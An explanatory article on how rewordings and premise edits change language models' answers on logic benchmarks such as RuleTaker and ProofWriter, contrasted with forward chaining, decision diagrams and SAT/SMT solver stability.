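# How small changes to premises or wording flip the conclusions of language models on logic tasks, and why symbolic reasoners differ

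## What is a logic task, and what counts as an attack on it?

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Computer programs have done this since the 1950s by applying fixed inference rules to formulas. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer the same kind of question directly from ordinary sentences, and they score well on many tests. But their answers are less stable than those scores suggest, because a model can get a question wrong after a rewording that leaves the logic unchanged, or give the same answer after an edit that changes the logic. Researchers make such edits to find out what a model's answers depend on, and call them adversarial attacks.

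A logic task consists of premises and a query, and the answer is whether the query follows from the premises. Some premises are facts about particular things ("Mark is smart"). The others are rules, which lead from facts to further facts ("Tall people are nice"). Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, illustrate the task with an example that shortens to this:

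| | English | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Mark is smart. | smart(Mark) |
| Rule | If Mark is smart then John is tall. | smart(Mark) → tall(John) |
| Rule | Tall people are nice. | ∀x (tall(x) → nice(x)) |
| Query | John is nice. | nice(John) |

The arrow stands for "if … then" and ∀x for "for every x". Mark is smart, so John is tall, so John is nice. The premises *entail* the query, meaning the query is true in every situation where all the premises are true. A single counterexample rules out entailment. For example, "Mark is nice" does not follow, because all three premises would still hold if Mark were smart, short and unpleasant and John were tall and nice. Entailment does not depend on whether the premises are plausible, so it does not matter that nobody would expect Mark's intelligence to affect John's height.

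### Open and closed worlds

"Mark is not nice" does not follow either, since Mark could be nice. The correct answer to the logic task, its *label*, then depends on a convention. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the premises neither prove nor disprove remains unknown. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) follows this convention and uses three labels: True if the premises prove the statement, False if they prove its negation, and Unknown if they prove neither. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises fail to prove counts as false, much as a traveler who finds no 3:15 train in the timetable concludes that there isn't one. Two labels are then enough, and "Mark is nice" is False.

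The convention also changes what "not" means. In closed-world datasets, it usually means *negation as failure*, where "Sarah is not happy" holds if every attempt to prove that Sarah is happy fails. The full example from Gaskell and colleagues includes the rule "Anyone who is not happy is smart", and no premise bears on Sarah's happiness. So "Sarah is smart" is True in a closed world but Unknown in an open world, where Sarah may be happy.

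Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, published matching datasets under both conventions, and researchers still treat the two separately. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) lists *ProofWriter* twice among its benchmarks because the open-world and closed-world versions have different label sets. A closed-world "True" is not strictly entailment as defined above, because the closed-world convention considers only the situation in which nothing holds beyond what the premises support.

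### Who does the deducing

A *language-model reasoner* reads the premises as text and produces the answer itself, with or without writing out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"). A *symbolic reasoner* is a program, such as the theorem prover Z3, that derives conclusions by applying fixed inference rules to formulas. It cannot take English as input, so a person or another program has to write the formulas.

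In a *translate-then-solve system*, as the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes it, a language model translates the text into a formal language, a solver does the deduction, and a language model puts the result back into words. The solver receives only the translation, and the survey warns that translation can lose information the solver needs.

### RuleTaker and the "soft theorem prover"

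Much of the research on attacks starts from the RuleTaker dataset. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built it for *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* to see whether a transformer, the type of neural network underlying today's language models, could learn deduction without any formulas in its input. Their program generated a random set of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules in symbols, derived everything that followed, and picked queries from both the derived statements and the unproven ones. It then used templates to turn the symbols into stiff English such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind." The labels were closed-world and evenly split between true and false, so guessing would score 50%. Because each label came from the formulas rather than a human annotator, anyone who edits a task can edit the formulas too and compute the new label.

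Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer, on these tasks, and it reached 99% accuracy on sets of facts and rules it had not seen. A version trained on proofs of at most three steps still got 97.6% of the five-step problems right. From this they concluded that transformers can act as limited "soft theorem provers" over language.

Clark and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually reasoning" and argued only that its outputs reliably matched those of a formal reasoner. The match was weaker in some of their tests. The best model scored 66.6% on rules and facts that crowdworkers had put into their own words, though training on such paraphrases raised accuracy to 98.8%. In another test, they systematically replaced every word in the data with a random one, which destroyed the grammar but kept the pattern. This change of names would not affect a theorem prover, but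 RoBERTa scored 83.3% after training on the altered data, compared with 99.3% on English.

This style of problem is now nearly too easy to be useful as a plain accuracy test. *Prove What You Can* (2026) reports 97.2% on *ProofWriter*, averaged over five language models that each translated the whole problem for a solver. Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. The best method in the same comparison averaged 88.4% on FOLIO, a collection of human-written arguments, and 78.8% on ProverQA, which adds distracting premises to problems in first-order logic.

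### Two ways to fail

An edit can leave the label unchanged (a *label-preserving edit*) or change it (a *label-changing edit*), and a good reasoner has to handle both. On the Allen Institute for AI's website, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson give an example of a label-changing edit that their model handled correctly. The premises said that metals conduct electricity, that iron things are metal and that nails are made of iron, and the model answered that nails conduct electricity. When they changed one rule so that iron things were insulators, which do not conduct, the model changed its answer to false.

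They also ran the test at scale by deleting one sentence at a time from the premises behind 5,904 true queries. They left out problems with negation, where deleting a sentence can make a query true. Deleting a sentence that the proof needs should change the answer to false. The model made that change in 81% of cases, whereas a theorem prover would make it every time. Deleting an irrelevant sentence should change nothing, and the model kept its answer over 99% of the time. Overall accuracy was 96.3%, but 93,232 of the deletions were irrelevant and only 20,746 mattered, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 82%.

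Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) name the two failures in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. Here f(x) is the model's answer to a task x, O(x) is the correct label, and x′ is the edited task. We assume that the model answered x correctly.

- The model is *fickle* if f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x).
- It is *obstinate* if f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the same failures sensitivity-based and invariance-based. RuleTaker's model was mainly obstinate in the deletion test. Testing for only one failure is risky, because a model that never changes its answer would pass a test for fickleness despite being obstinate. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when training a network to withstand synonym swaps made it worse at detecting antonyms.

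### Why a small edit may not keep the meaning

Replacing a word or two with synonyms can change the correct answer to a logic task, although attacks on text classifiers usually assume that it doesn't. If "Mark is smart" becomes "Mark is intelligent" in the example above, the formal version contains intelligent(Mark), but the rule about John requires smart(Mark), which is no longer among the premises. The correct answer for "John is nice" then changes from True to False in a closed world, or to Unknown in an open one.

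An experimenter who keeps the old label will then count the attack as a success if the model switches to "false", which is now correct, and count the model as robust if it still answers "true". Gaskell and colleagues measured the effect of this error while building their own attack, LAVA, which uses a symbolic solver to recompute the label after each edit. Two standard synonym-swapping attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler, appeared to succeed against a RuleTaker model 81% and 84% of the time. With recomputed labels, the figures fell to 22% and 10%, because most of the apparent failures were correct answers to the changed questions.

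Only stated premises count in these datasets, so the formal label stands, even though intelligent people are smart and a sensible reader could supply the missing rule. But a model that answers "true" here may be relying on the meanings of the words rather than making a faulty deduction, so this item is weaker evidence of bad logic than one without synonyms.

The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it changes the correct label. Sanyal and colleagues start with the fact "Charlie is tall", the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall", and the query "Erin is kind". Adding "and round" to the end of the rule changes the label from True to Unknown. Adding "or round" instead leaves it True, as does rewriting the whole rule as the logically equivalent "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall".

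### Counting the failures

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted edits after which the model's answer is wrong by the recomputed label. Suppose an attacker edits 200 tasks, of which the model had answered 160 correctly. After the edits, the model is wrong on 70 tasks, including 30 that it had already answered incorrectly. The rate is 70/200, or 35%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses another common definition, which counts only the tasks that the model first answered correctly. That gives 40/160, or 25%. The choice of definition matters for a weak model but makes little difference for one with 99% accuracy.

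For label-preserving edits it is more informative to look at each original and its edited twin as a pair. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sort the pairs by outcome for yes/no questions. R is the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. Every pair falls under one of these headings, which gives

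- R + D + U = 1
- mean accuracy = R + U/2
- invariance = R + D

The accuracy formula holds because a pair contributes two correct answers out of two, one out of two, or none. Invariance is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer twice, right or wrong, and R on its own is *robust correctness*. (With three labels, two wrong answers can differ from each other, so agreement may fall below R + D.)

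Jiang and Zhai described a line of people by comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one given person stood in front of another. For the second version, they shuffled the premises and turned some of them around ("Bob is behind Amy"). With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that answered without a chain of thought, had R = 56.8% and U = 32.7%, leaving D = 10.5%. Its mean accuracy was therefore about 73% and its invariance 67.3%. The wording decided the outcome for almost a third of the pairs, which the accuracy figure alone would not show. A model with R = 73%, D = 27% and U = 0 would have the same accuracy and no dependence on wording.

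Comparing accuracy before and after the edit does not show how many answers flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Pooled over all sizes, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the edited ones, but 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right. *perturber* (2026) describes the same effect outside logic tasks, where one type of edit changed about fifty answers on every model but left accuracy almost unchanged.

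Invariance can also be misleading. A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly invariant, and it is right half the time on a balanced yes/no test. On pairs where the correct answer changes, a model that gives the same answer twice must get at least one wrong.

### Flips without an edit

Some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same, because language models usually pick each next word partly at random. A parameter called temperature controls the degree of randomness, and setting it to zero reduces the variation but does not always remove it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, although outputs with different wording can still give the same yes-or-no answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*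 (2025) suggests that the remaining variation may arise because computers add rounded numbers in varying order and because a cloud service may send identical requests to different hardware.

Sending the unedited prompt twice shows how often a model's answers differ without any change in wording. Jiang and Zhai did this for the line-of-people task. GPT-4.1 gave different answers to 12.1% of the edited pairs and 3.6% of the exact repeats, while GPT-5-mini did so for 32.9% and 24.9%. Subtracting the rate for repeats leaves about eight percentage points for each model, so the two seem similarly sensitive to wording, even though GPT-5-mini's answers differed nearly three times as often on the edited pairs. The subtraction is only rough, because the edited wording may itself make a model less certain, and Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original prompts.

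Repeating the same prompt also cannot show that a particular edit matters more than a harmless rewording would. That requires a comparison with ordinary paraphrases, which *Compared to What?* (2026) made for edits to a single targeted detail of a prompt. Of 14 effects that were significant when compared with repeated sampling, 12 were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, and the paraphrase test was stricter, so switching the baseline to paraphrases may not explain the whole drop.

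## Why does rule-based deduction ignore irrelevant changes?

The simplest symbolic reasoner is a program that does *forward chaining*: it applies every rule whose conditions it has already established, and repeats this until nothing new appears. It accepts facts and rules of the form "if A and B then C". A rule can have any number of conditions, but it has a single conclusion and contains no "not". Logicians call such sentences *definite clauses*. Here is a theory (a set of facts and rules) with six of them:

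| | English | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The switch is up. | up |
| 2 | The battery is charged. | charged |
| 3 | If the switch is up and the battery is charged, the lamp is lit. | up ∧ charged → lit |
| 4 | If the lamp is lit, the room is bright. | lit → bright |
| 5 | If the curtains are open, the room is bright. | open → bright |
| 6 | If the room is bright, the cat is awake. | bright → awake |

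The symbol ∧ stands for "and". The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Propositional Definite Clauses*, gives the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode, which amount to this:

1. Start with an empty set C.
2. Find a sentence whose conditions are all in C and whose conclusion is not. (A fact has no conditions, so it qualifies from the start.)
3. Add the conclusion to C and go back to step 2. If no sentence qualifies, stop.

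Suppose the program reads the list from top to bottom and then starts again at the top. Sentences 1 and 2 put *up* and *charged* into C. Both conditions of sentence 3 now hold, so the program adds *lit*, and sentence 4 then gives *bright*. Sentence 5 is no use, because nothing has put *open* into C. Sentence 6 gives *awake*. A second pass finds nothing to add, and the program stops with

C = {up, charged, lit, bright, awake}.

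"The cat is awake" is in C, so it follows from the premises. "The curtains are open" is not in C and does not follow, so it is False in a closed world and Unknown in an open one. The program always stops because it uses each sentence at most once.

### The smallest closed set

We can also define C without mentioning steps. A set of statements is *closed* if it contains every fact and, whenever it contains all the conditions of a rule, also contains the rule's conclusion. C is the smallest closed set. In the example, {up, charged} is not closed, because sentence 3 requires *lit*. Adding *open* to C would give another closed set, but not the smallest one.

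Sergot (2005), in *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*, explains why there is always exactly one smallest closed set. At least one closed set exists, because the set of all statements in the theory is closed. If the overlap of all the closed sets contains a rule's conditions, then every closed set contains them and therefore also contains the rule's conclusion. The conclusion is then in the overlap too, so the overlap is closed. It is the smallest closed set because it lies inside every other one.

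Forward chaining produces exactly this set. C stays inside every closed set X, because the first statement the program added from outside X would have to come from a sentence whose conditions were all in X, and X would then already contain the conclusion. When the program stops, C is closed, since otherwise there would still be a conclusion to add.

Requiring the smallest closed set matters when rules are circular. Suppose the whole theory is "If the lamp is lit, the room is bright" and "If the room is bright, the lamp is lit". Neither "the lamp is lit" nor "the room is bright" follows, because the empty set is closed under these rules. The set {lit, bright} is also closed, since each statement implies the other, but it is not the smallest.

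C, the set that forward chaining finds, also contains exactly the statements that the premises entail. Any set of statements describes a situation in which those statements are true and all others are false, and the premises all hold in that situation exactly when the set is closed. A statement in C belongs to every closed set, so it is true in every situation where the premises hold. A statement outside C is false in the situation that C describes, where the premises hold because C is closed, so the premises don't entail it.

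### Rerunning the program after an edit

The table shows what the same program does after various edits to the original six sentences.

| Edit | Statements in the order they enter C | Is the cat awake? |
|---|---|---|
| None | up, charged, lit, bright, awake | Yes |
| Reverse the order of the sentences | charged, up, lit, bright, awake | Yes |
| State sentence 2 twice | up, charged, lit, bright, awake | Yes |
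| Write "blick" for "lit" throughout | up, charged, blick, bright, awake | Yes |
| Add "The moon is full" and "If the lamp is lit, moths gather" | up, charged, lit, bright, awake, moon, moths | Yes |
| Replace sentence 6 with "If the cat is not awake, the room is not bright" | up, charged, lit, bright, awake | Yes |
| Delete sentence 5 | up, charged, lit, bright, awake | Yes |
| Delete sentence 2 | up | Does not follow |
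| Replace sentence 2 with "The curtains are open" | up, open, bright, awake | Yes |

*Order and repetition* cannot matter, because the definition of a closed set refers only to which sentences the theory contains. Shuffling or repeating them leaves the closed sets as they were, including the smallest. Order does affect the amount of work. With the sentences reversed, this program needs five passes instead of two, because after the first pass it gains at most one conclusion per pass. (A better program keeps an index of which rules are waiting for which statements, and its running time then grows only in proportion to the size of the theory.)

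*Renaming* works much the same way. If every name is replaced and different names stay different, a set is closed before the change exactly when its renamed version is closed afterwards. The smallest closed set is therefore the original one with the names replaced. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that the computer "does not know the meaning of these names", and course notes at Tallinn University of Technology give this as the reason computers are suited to deduction, since logical consequence does not depend on meaning.

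The renaming must be consistent. If "charged" becomes "full" in sentence 2 but not in sentence 3, one of the rule's conditions is no longer met and C shrinks to {up, full}. This is the synonym problem that Gaskell and colleagues found in ordinary text attacks. Merging two names can add conclusions that didn't follow before. Suppose sentence 2 is missing, so C is just {up}, and someone replaces "open" with "up". Sentence 5 now makes the room bright whenever the switch is up, and the cat wakes without any battery.

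Adding facts or rules to a theory never removes a conclusion, a property known as monotonicity. Any set closed under the longer theory is also closed under the shorter one, so it contains all of the shorter theory's conclusions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, state the property for proofs, writing that "Any additional facts and rules can be freely added". The argument requires rules without negation as failure, because negation as failure lets a new fact block a rule that used to apply.

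Monotonicity still allows an added sentence to create a conclusion. However, padding creates no new conclusions among the original theory's statements if every added sentence concludes something that theory never mentions, as with the moon and the moths. C together with all the new statements is closed under the old sentences, which involve only old statements, and under the added ones, because it already contains whatever they conclude. The new smallest closed set lies inside this set, so it contains no old statement that was not in C. The rule about moths is harmless even though its condition is an old statement, because nothing in the original theory depends on moths.

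*Equivalent rules* are true in the same situations. Swapping one for another doesn't change what the premises entail, because that depends only on the situations in which the premises are all true. The replacement for sentence 6 in the table is its *contrapositive*, which reverses the two halves and negates both. Forward chaining cannot use the contrapositive directly because it contains "not", so the program must first rewrite formulas in a standard form. Both versions of sentence 6 then become "The cat is awake or the room is not bright", which is another way of writing bright → awake, and the trace proceeds as before.

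Classical logic lets us reorder premises (*exchange*), use one premise several times (*contraction*), and add premises (*weakening*). Grove points out in *Structural rules* that writing the premises as a set already assumes their order makes no difference. The systems described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics* drop one or more of these three rules. Pientka (2025), in *Introduction to Logical Foundations*, motivates dropping contraction with a shop where tea costs one dollar and coffee costs two. If we can use a premise twice, a single dollar buys coffee. So repetition is irrelevant only for premises that remain available after use, as the facts in an ordinary logic task do.

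### When the answer should change

Deleting sentence 2 leaves one of the lamp rule's conditions unmet, and nothing else makes the room bright, so it no longer follows that the cat is awake. Deleting sentence 5 has no effect because no derivation used it. In the last row of the table, the battery fact is gone, but the open curtains provide another way to derive *bright*. The answer about the cat therefore stays the same, although "The lamp is lit" no longer follows.

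Deleting a sentence from a theory removes a conclusion exactly when every derivation of that conclusion uses the sentence. A model cannot determine this from the deleted sentence alone, because it depends on whether the conclusion can still be derived from the remaining sentences.

Forward chaining would make no mistakes on Clark and colleagues' deletion test, but a perfect score isn't necessarily evidence of reliability. Zhang and colleagues computed the labels for one of their datasets by forward chaining, so a forward-chaining program would get a perfect score on it just by reproducing those labels. The case for forward chaining's reliability rests on the proofs above, which cover every theory of this kind, not just those in a test set.

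### Rules about everyone

"Tall people are nice" applies to everyone, so it stands for one rule per person. *Proofs and Substitutions*, from the same textbook, extends forward chaining to such rules and allows a proof to use several instances of one rule. In the earlier example about Mark and John, the general rule becomes tall(Mark) → nice(Mark) and tall(John) → nice(John), and the program derives smart(Mark), tall(John) and nice(John) in turn. A finite list of names gives finitely many instances, and the arguments above still apply.

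The list can grow forever once a formula can build new names out of old ones. Given "Ann is a person" and "Every person's mother is a person", the program adds Ann's mother, her mother's mother and so on without end. First-order logic, the language of many theorem provers, allows such formulas, and it also allows "not", "or" and "there is" anywhere in a formula. Plain forward chaining cannot handle all of this, so many provers instead add the assumption that the query is false to the premises and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. A contradiction means that no situation makes the premises true and the query false, so the premises entail the query.

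Write Γ for the premises and q for the query. Γ ⊢ q means that the prover's rules can derive q from Γ, and Γ ⊨ q means that Γ entails q. Then

- the prover is *sound* if Γ ⊢ q guarantees Γ ⊨ q
- the prover is *complete* if Γ ⊨ q guarantees Γ ⊢ q.

Soundness means that no rewording or padding can make the prover prove something that does not follow. Completeness means that if a conclusion still follows after an edit, it still has a proof. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that never proves anything is sound and one that declares everything proved is complete.

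A prover with both properties can derive exactly what the premises entail, so whatever leaves entailment alone also leaves provability alone. For first-order logic the arguments are again short. Reordered, repeated or equivalently rewritten premises are true in the same situations as before. A new premise can rule out situations but cannot bring in new ones, so a query that was true in all of them stays true. Consistent renaming only relabels the situations. An addition in a wholly separate vocabulary does not create conclusions in the old one either, provided that it implies nothing about how many things exist and does not contradict itself. (Anything at all follows from contradictory premises.)

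A first-order prover is not guaranteed to give an answer when a query does not follow from the premises. Lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, list two outcomes for such a prover, which either finds a refutation in finite time or runs forever and leaves the question open. In practice, there is sometimes a third outcome, in which the prover runs out of new consequences or a companion program finds a counterexample, which shows that the query does not follow. But no program can settle every first-order problem, however long it runs. If a prover has found nothing after an hour, there may be no proof, or the proof may take two hours. Real provers also have time limits, so a logically irrelevant edit that slows the search can turn a "yes" into an "unknown".

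### One graph for every equivalent formula

Propositional logic deals only with whole statements, such as "The switch is up", and has no rules about everyone. With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, so a program can in principle check them all. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) describes a way to store formulas in this logic so that equivalent ones become the same graph, which can be read like a flowchart of yes/no questions.

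Suppose that a lamp can run on mains power or on a battery, so that it is lit exactly when

(mains ∨ charged) ∧ up,

where ∨ stands for "or". Fix an order for the questions, say *mains*, *charged*, *up*. A full decision tree asks about all three along every path, which takes seven question boxes and eight endings. Bryant then shrinks the tree with three rules:

- Merge all endings that have the same value.
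- Merge two boxes if they ask the same question and their "yes" and "no" branches lead to the same places.
- Remove a box if "yes" and "no" lead to the same place.

After merging the eight endings into two, the program can merge three of the boxes that ask about *up* and discard the fourth, which leads to "false" either way. If the mains is on, the battery question makes no difference, so that box goes too. Three boxes remain:

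| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mains on? | Ask about the battery | Ask about the switch |
| Is the battery charged? | False | Ask about the switch |
| Is the switch up? | False | True |

This is the *reduced ordered binary decision diagram* of the formula. Now take two other ways of writing the same condition, with ¬ for "not":

(mains ∧ up) ∨ (charged ∧ up)

¬(¬up ∨ (¬mains ∧ ¬charged))

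The two formulas look quite different, but both give the same three boxes. The first box tests the first statement in the order that can affect the result. Its branches lead to diagrams for what remains of the formula once we know whether that statement is true, and the same rule determines those diagrams. The result therefore depends only on when the formula is true, not on how it is written.

The diagrams also give a test for entailment. The premises entail the query exactly when the diagram for "all the premises are true and the query is false" shrinks to the single ending "false". Adding the premise "The moon is full or it is not" adds no box, because its truth doesn't depend on the moon. Adding "The moon is full" does add a box to the diagram of the premises, because it adds information, but it doesn't change the result of the test.

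The drawback is the diagram's size, which can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Bryant considers the formula (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ bₙ). If the order keeps each a next to its b, the diagram has 2n boxes. If all the a's come first, it has 2(2ⁿ − 1). For n = 20, the first order gives 40 boxes and the second gives more than two million. A bad order never makes the answer wrong, but it can make the diagram too big to build. For some functions, such as the middle digits of a binary multiplication, no order keeps the diagram small.

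Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, use these diagrams to give a language model a representation that stays the same when the premises change form. They order the finite list of statements in each problem by starting from the query and collecting the facts and rules that bear on it. Two versions of a problem are certain to share a diagram only if this procedure gives them the same order.

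### The formulas have to come from somewhere

All of these guarantees apply to formulas, not to English sentences. Consider "The lamp is lit if the switch is up and the mains is on or the battery is charged." This can be read as up ∧ (mains ∨ charged), the condition used above, or as (up ∧ mains) ∨ charged. If the battery is charged and the switch is down, the lamp is off on the first reading and lit on the second. The two formulas have different diagrams, and a sound and complete prover will reason correctly from either, but it cannot determine which one the writer meant.

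Someone also has to decide which phrases mean the same thing, such as whether a "full" battery is a charged one. In the textbook, the designer of the knowledge base chooses the symbols and keeps track of what they mean. Rewording the English is therefore guaranteed to preserve the conclusions only if the new version still translates into equivalent formulas. When a language model does the translating, we can no longer prove that it will.

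## When do small changes upset a symbolic reasoner?

A symbolic reasoner matches names letter by letter, so one typing error can make it miss a conclusion. Suppose someone enters sentence 3 of the lamp theory as up ∧ chraged → lit, a mistake a human reader would probably not notice. Forward chaining then stops at C = {up, charged}. The program treats "chraged" as a separate statement that no premise supports, so it reports that "The cat is awake" does not follow.

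Some input languages catch such errors by requiring a declaration for every name. One is SMT-LIB, the standard language for solvers such as Z3, so Z3 would reject the undeclared "chraged" instead of giving a misleading answer. Declarations don't help with synonyms, because a writer can declare both "charged" and "full" and still forget to add full → charged.

### One contradiction proves everything

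Now suppose the lamp theory is spelled correctly but also contains "The switch is not up", perhaps because two people filled in the list on different days. Classical logic can then prove that the curtains are open:

1. The switch is up. (Premise)
2. The switch is up or the curtains are open. (From 1, because an "or" statement needs only one true half)
3. The switch is not up. (Premise)
4. The curtains are open. (From 2 and 3)

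The same steps would prove that the curtains are closed, or anything else. Logicians call this *explosion*. It fits the definition of entailment, because a counterexample would need a situation where all the premises are true, and there is none. The prover is still sound, but its proofs are no longer informative. On a test with the labels True, False and Unknown, it could prove both the query and its negation with such premises, so a program that tries the query first would always answer True.

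Definite clauses contain no "not", so they cannot contradict each other and forward chaining cannot explode. The risk is in provers that assume the query is false and look for a contradiction, because when the premises contradict each other, these provers can find one without using the query. A simple safeguard is to run the prover on the premises alone first. If it finds a contradiction, nothing it proves from them should count. But no program can confirm consistency for every consistent set of first-order premises, and finding a contradiction does not show which sentence about the switch is wrong.

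*Paraconsistent logics* change the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer proves everything. One of them, the Logic of Paradox, allows a statement to be both true and false. If "The switch is up" is both, lines 1 to 3 all count as true even when "The curtains are open" is only false, so line 4 doesn't follow from lines 2 and 3. But if "if A then B" means "not A or B", applying an ordinary rule is the same kind of step, so the logic blocks that too unless it has a different "if".

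Another approach keeps classical logic but applies it only to the largest consistent subsets of the premises, and accepts only conclusions that follow from every one of these subsets. The lamp theory has two such subsets, one without "The switch is up" and one without "The switch is not up". "The battery is charged" follows from both, so the reasoner still concludes it. "The cat is awake" follows only from the subset that contains "The switch is up", so the reasoner no longer concludes it. Adding a contradictory premise can therefore still remove conclusions, but it no longer makes every statement provable.

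### When a new fact withdraws a conclusion

Negation as failure also lets an added fact remove a conclusion, even when the premises are consistent. Take a program that controls a door:

- Ann has a pass, Bob has a pass, and Bob is banned.
- Anyone who has a pass and is not banned may enter.
- Anyone who has a pass and may not enter must see the guard.

The program fails to prove that Ann is banned, so Ann may enter. Bob must see the guard. If we add "Ann is banned", the program withdraws "Ann may enter" and concludes that Ann must see the guard.

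This behavior is correct because the rule has an exception for banned people, so the door should not open for Ann once she is banned. In a logic task, adding the ban is a label-changing edit, and a reasoner that kept its old answer would be wrong.

Negation as failure becomes a weakness when the facts come from someone with a reason to lie. An attacker who can only add facts to definite clauses can create conclusions but never remove any, whereas with negation as failure the attacker can do both, so a false report that Ann is banned is enough to lock her out. Leaving out a fact can be just as effective, since the door opens for Bob if he can keep his ban off the list. A clerk who types "Bob is baned" also lets him in, so a spelling mistake can create a conclusion as well as lose one.

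Even a rule about an unrelated subject can upset a symbolic reasoner. Answer-set solvers handle negation as failure by looking for answer sets, which *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes as models in which every true statement has a derivation without circular support. Suppose we add "If the moon is not full, the moon is full" to the door rules. A set that leaves out "The moon is full" violates the new rule, and a set that includes it has no support for it. No answer set exists, so the solver reports that the whole program, including the door rules, is inconsistent. Other treatments of negation as failure would leave only "The moon is full" undecided.

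### The right answer, too late

Some edits don't change the answer but make the program take far longer to find it. *SAT solvers* look for a way to make a propositional formula true. They return "sat" if they find one and "unsat" if they prove none exists. *SMT solvers*, such as Z3 and cvc5, also handle numbers, strings and other kinds of data. To test whether premises entail a query, we give the solver the premises and the negated query. If it returns "unsat", the query follows.

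Consider these four clauses:

| | Clause |
|---|---|
| 1 | x ∨ y |
| 2 | x ∨ ¬y |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ y |
| 4 | ¬x ∨ ¬y |

Each clause rules out one of the four combinations of x and y, so the answer is "unsat". A simple solver guesses a value, follows the consequences and backs up when it hits a contradiction. If it starts with x, it needs two guesses: when x is false, clause 1 requires y and clause 2 forbids it, and when x is true, clauses 3 and 4 do the same. If the file also mentions 20 irrelevant statements and the solver guesses those first, it will rediscover the same contradiction under each of their 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million times.

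Modern solvers escape this trap by recording why a guess failed, but they still have to choose what to guess first, and that choice can depend on the order of the input. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule (2019) measured this effect on seven leading SAT solvers. They ran 20 versions of each of 849 problems from the 2016 and 2017 solver competitions, reordering variables or clauses and swapping "true" and "false" for some variables. Each run had a limit of 5,000 seconds.

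Scrambling the problems changed the totals only a little. On the 350 problems from 2017, the solver CaDiCaL solved 180 of the originals and an average of 175 across the scrambled versions. The best solver went from 208 to 204 and stayed in first place however the problems were scrambled. One way of reordering clauses helped Glucose, another solver, solve ten more problems. These totals can hide larger changes, because a newly solved problem cancels out a newly unsolved one. CaDiCaL's drop was larger on the 2016 application problems, from 154 to 146. Biere and Heule suggest that solvers may be overfitted to the older problems, which their developers had used for tuning, but say the difference between the years could be a coincidence.

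Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, ran a similar test on SMT solvers used for program verification, which must prove that code meets its specification. They took 17,043 queries from six projects and made 180 variants of each: 60 by shuffling the premises, 60 by renaming symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. They ran Z3 on each variant for up to 60 seconds. They called a query stable if Z3 could prove at least 95% of its variants, unsolvable if it could prove fewer than 5%, and unstable if the rate fell in between or the three kinds of change gave different verdicts. With the newest version of Z3, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and 5.0% in the worst project. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds barely changed the unstable share.

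Between two versions of Z3, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of them to two small code changes that affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement. Z3's developers independently identified the same two changes and fixed the problem. This fits a suggestion by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, that instability often comes from fixable engineering problems rather than a theoretical limit.

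Irrelevant premises seem to be a bigger cause of instability. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing query sets to them. They built a tool that filters out these premises before the solver starts. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) describes another remedy, rewriting each query into a standard form so that shuffled or renamed versions look alike to the solver.

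The rate of instability depends heavily on the problems. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reran the *Mariposa* test on projects written for a newer verifier, Verus. None of the 363 queries in one project was unstable, and only 5 of 1,472 were in another. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) looked at other uses of Z3 and cvc5 and shuffled only the premises. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Among queries that had timed out on at least one of the solvers, the share reached 29%. These figures aren't directly comparable with *Mariposa*'s because the two papers define instability differently. In some cases, the original ordering took nearly 16 minutes and a shuffled one took almost no time.

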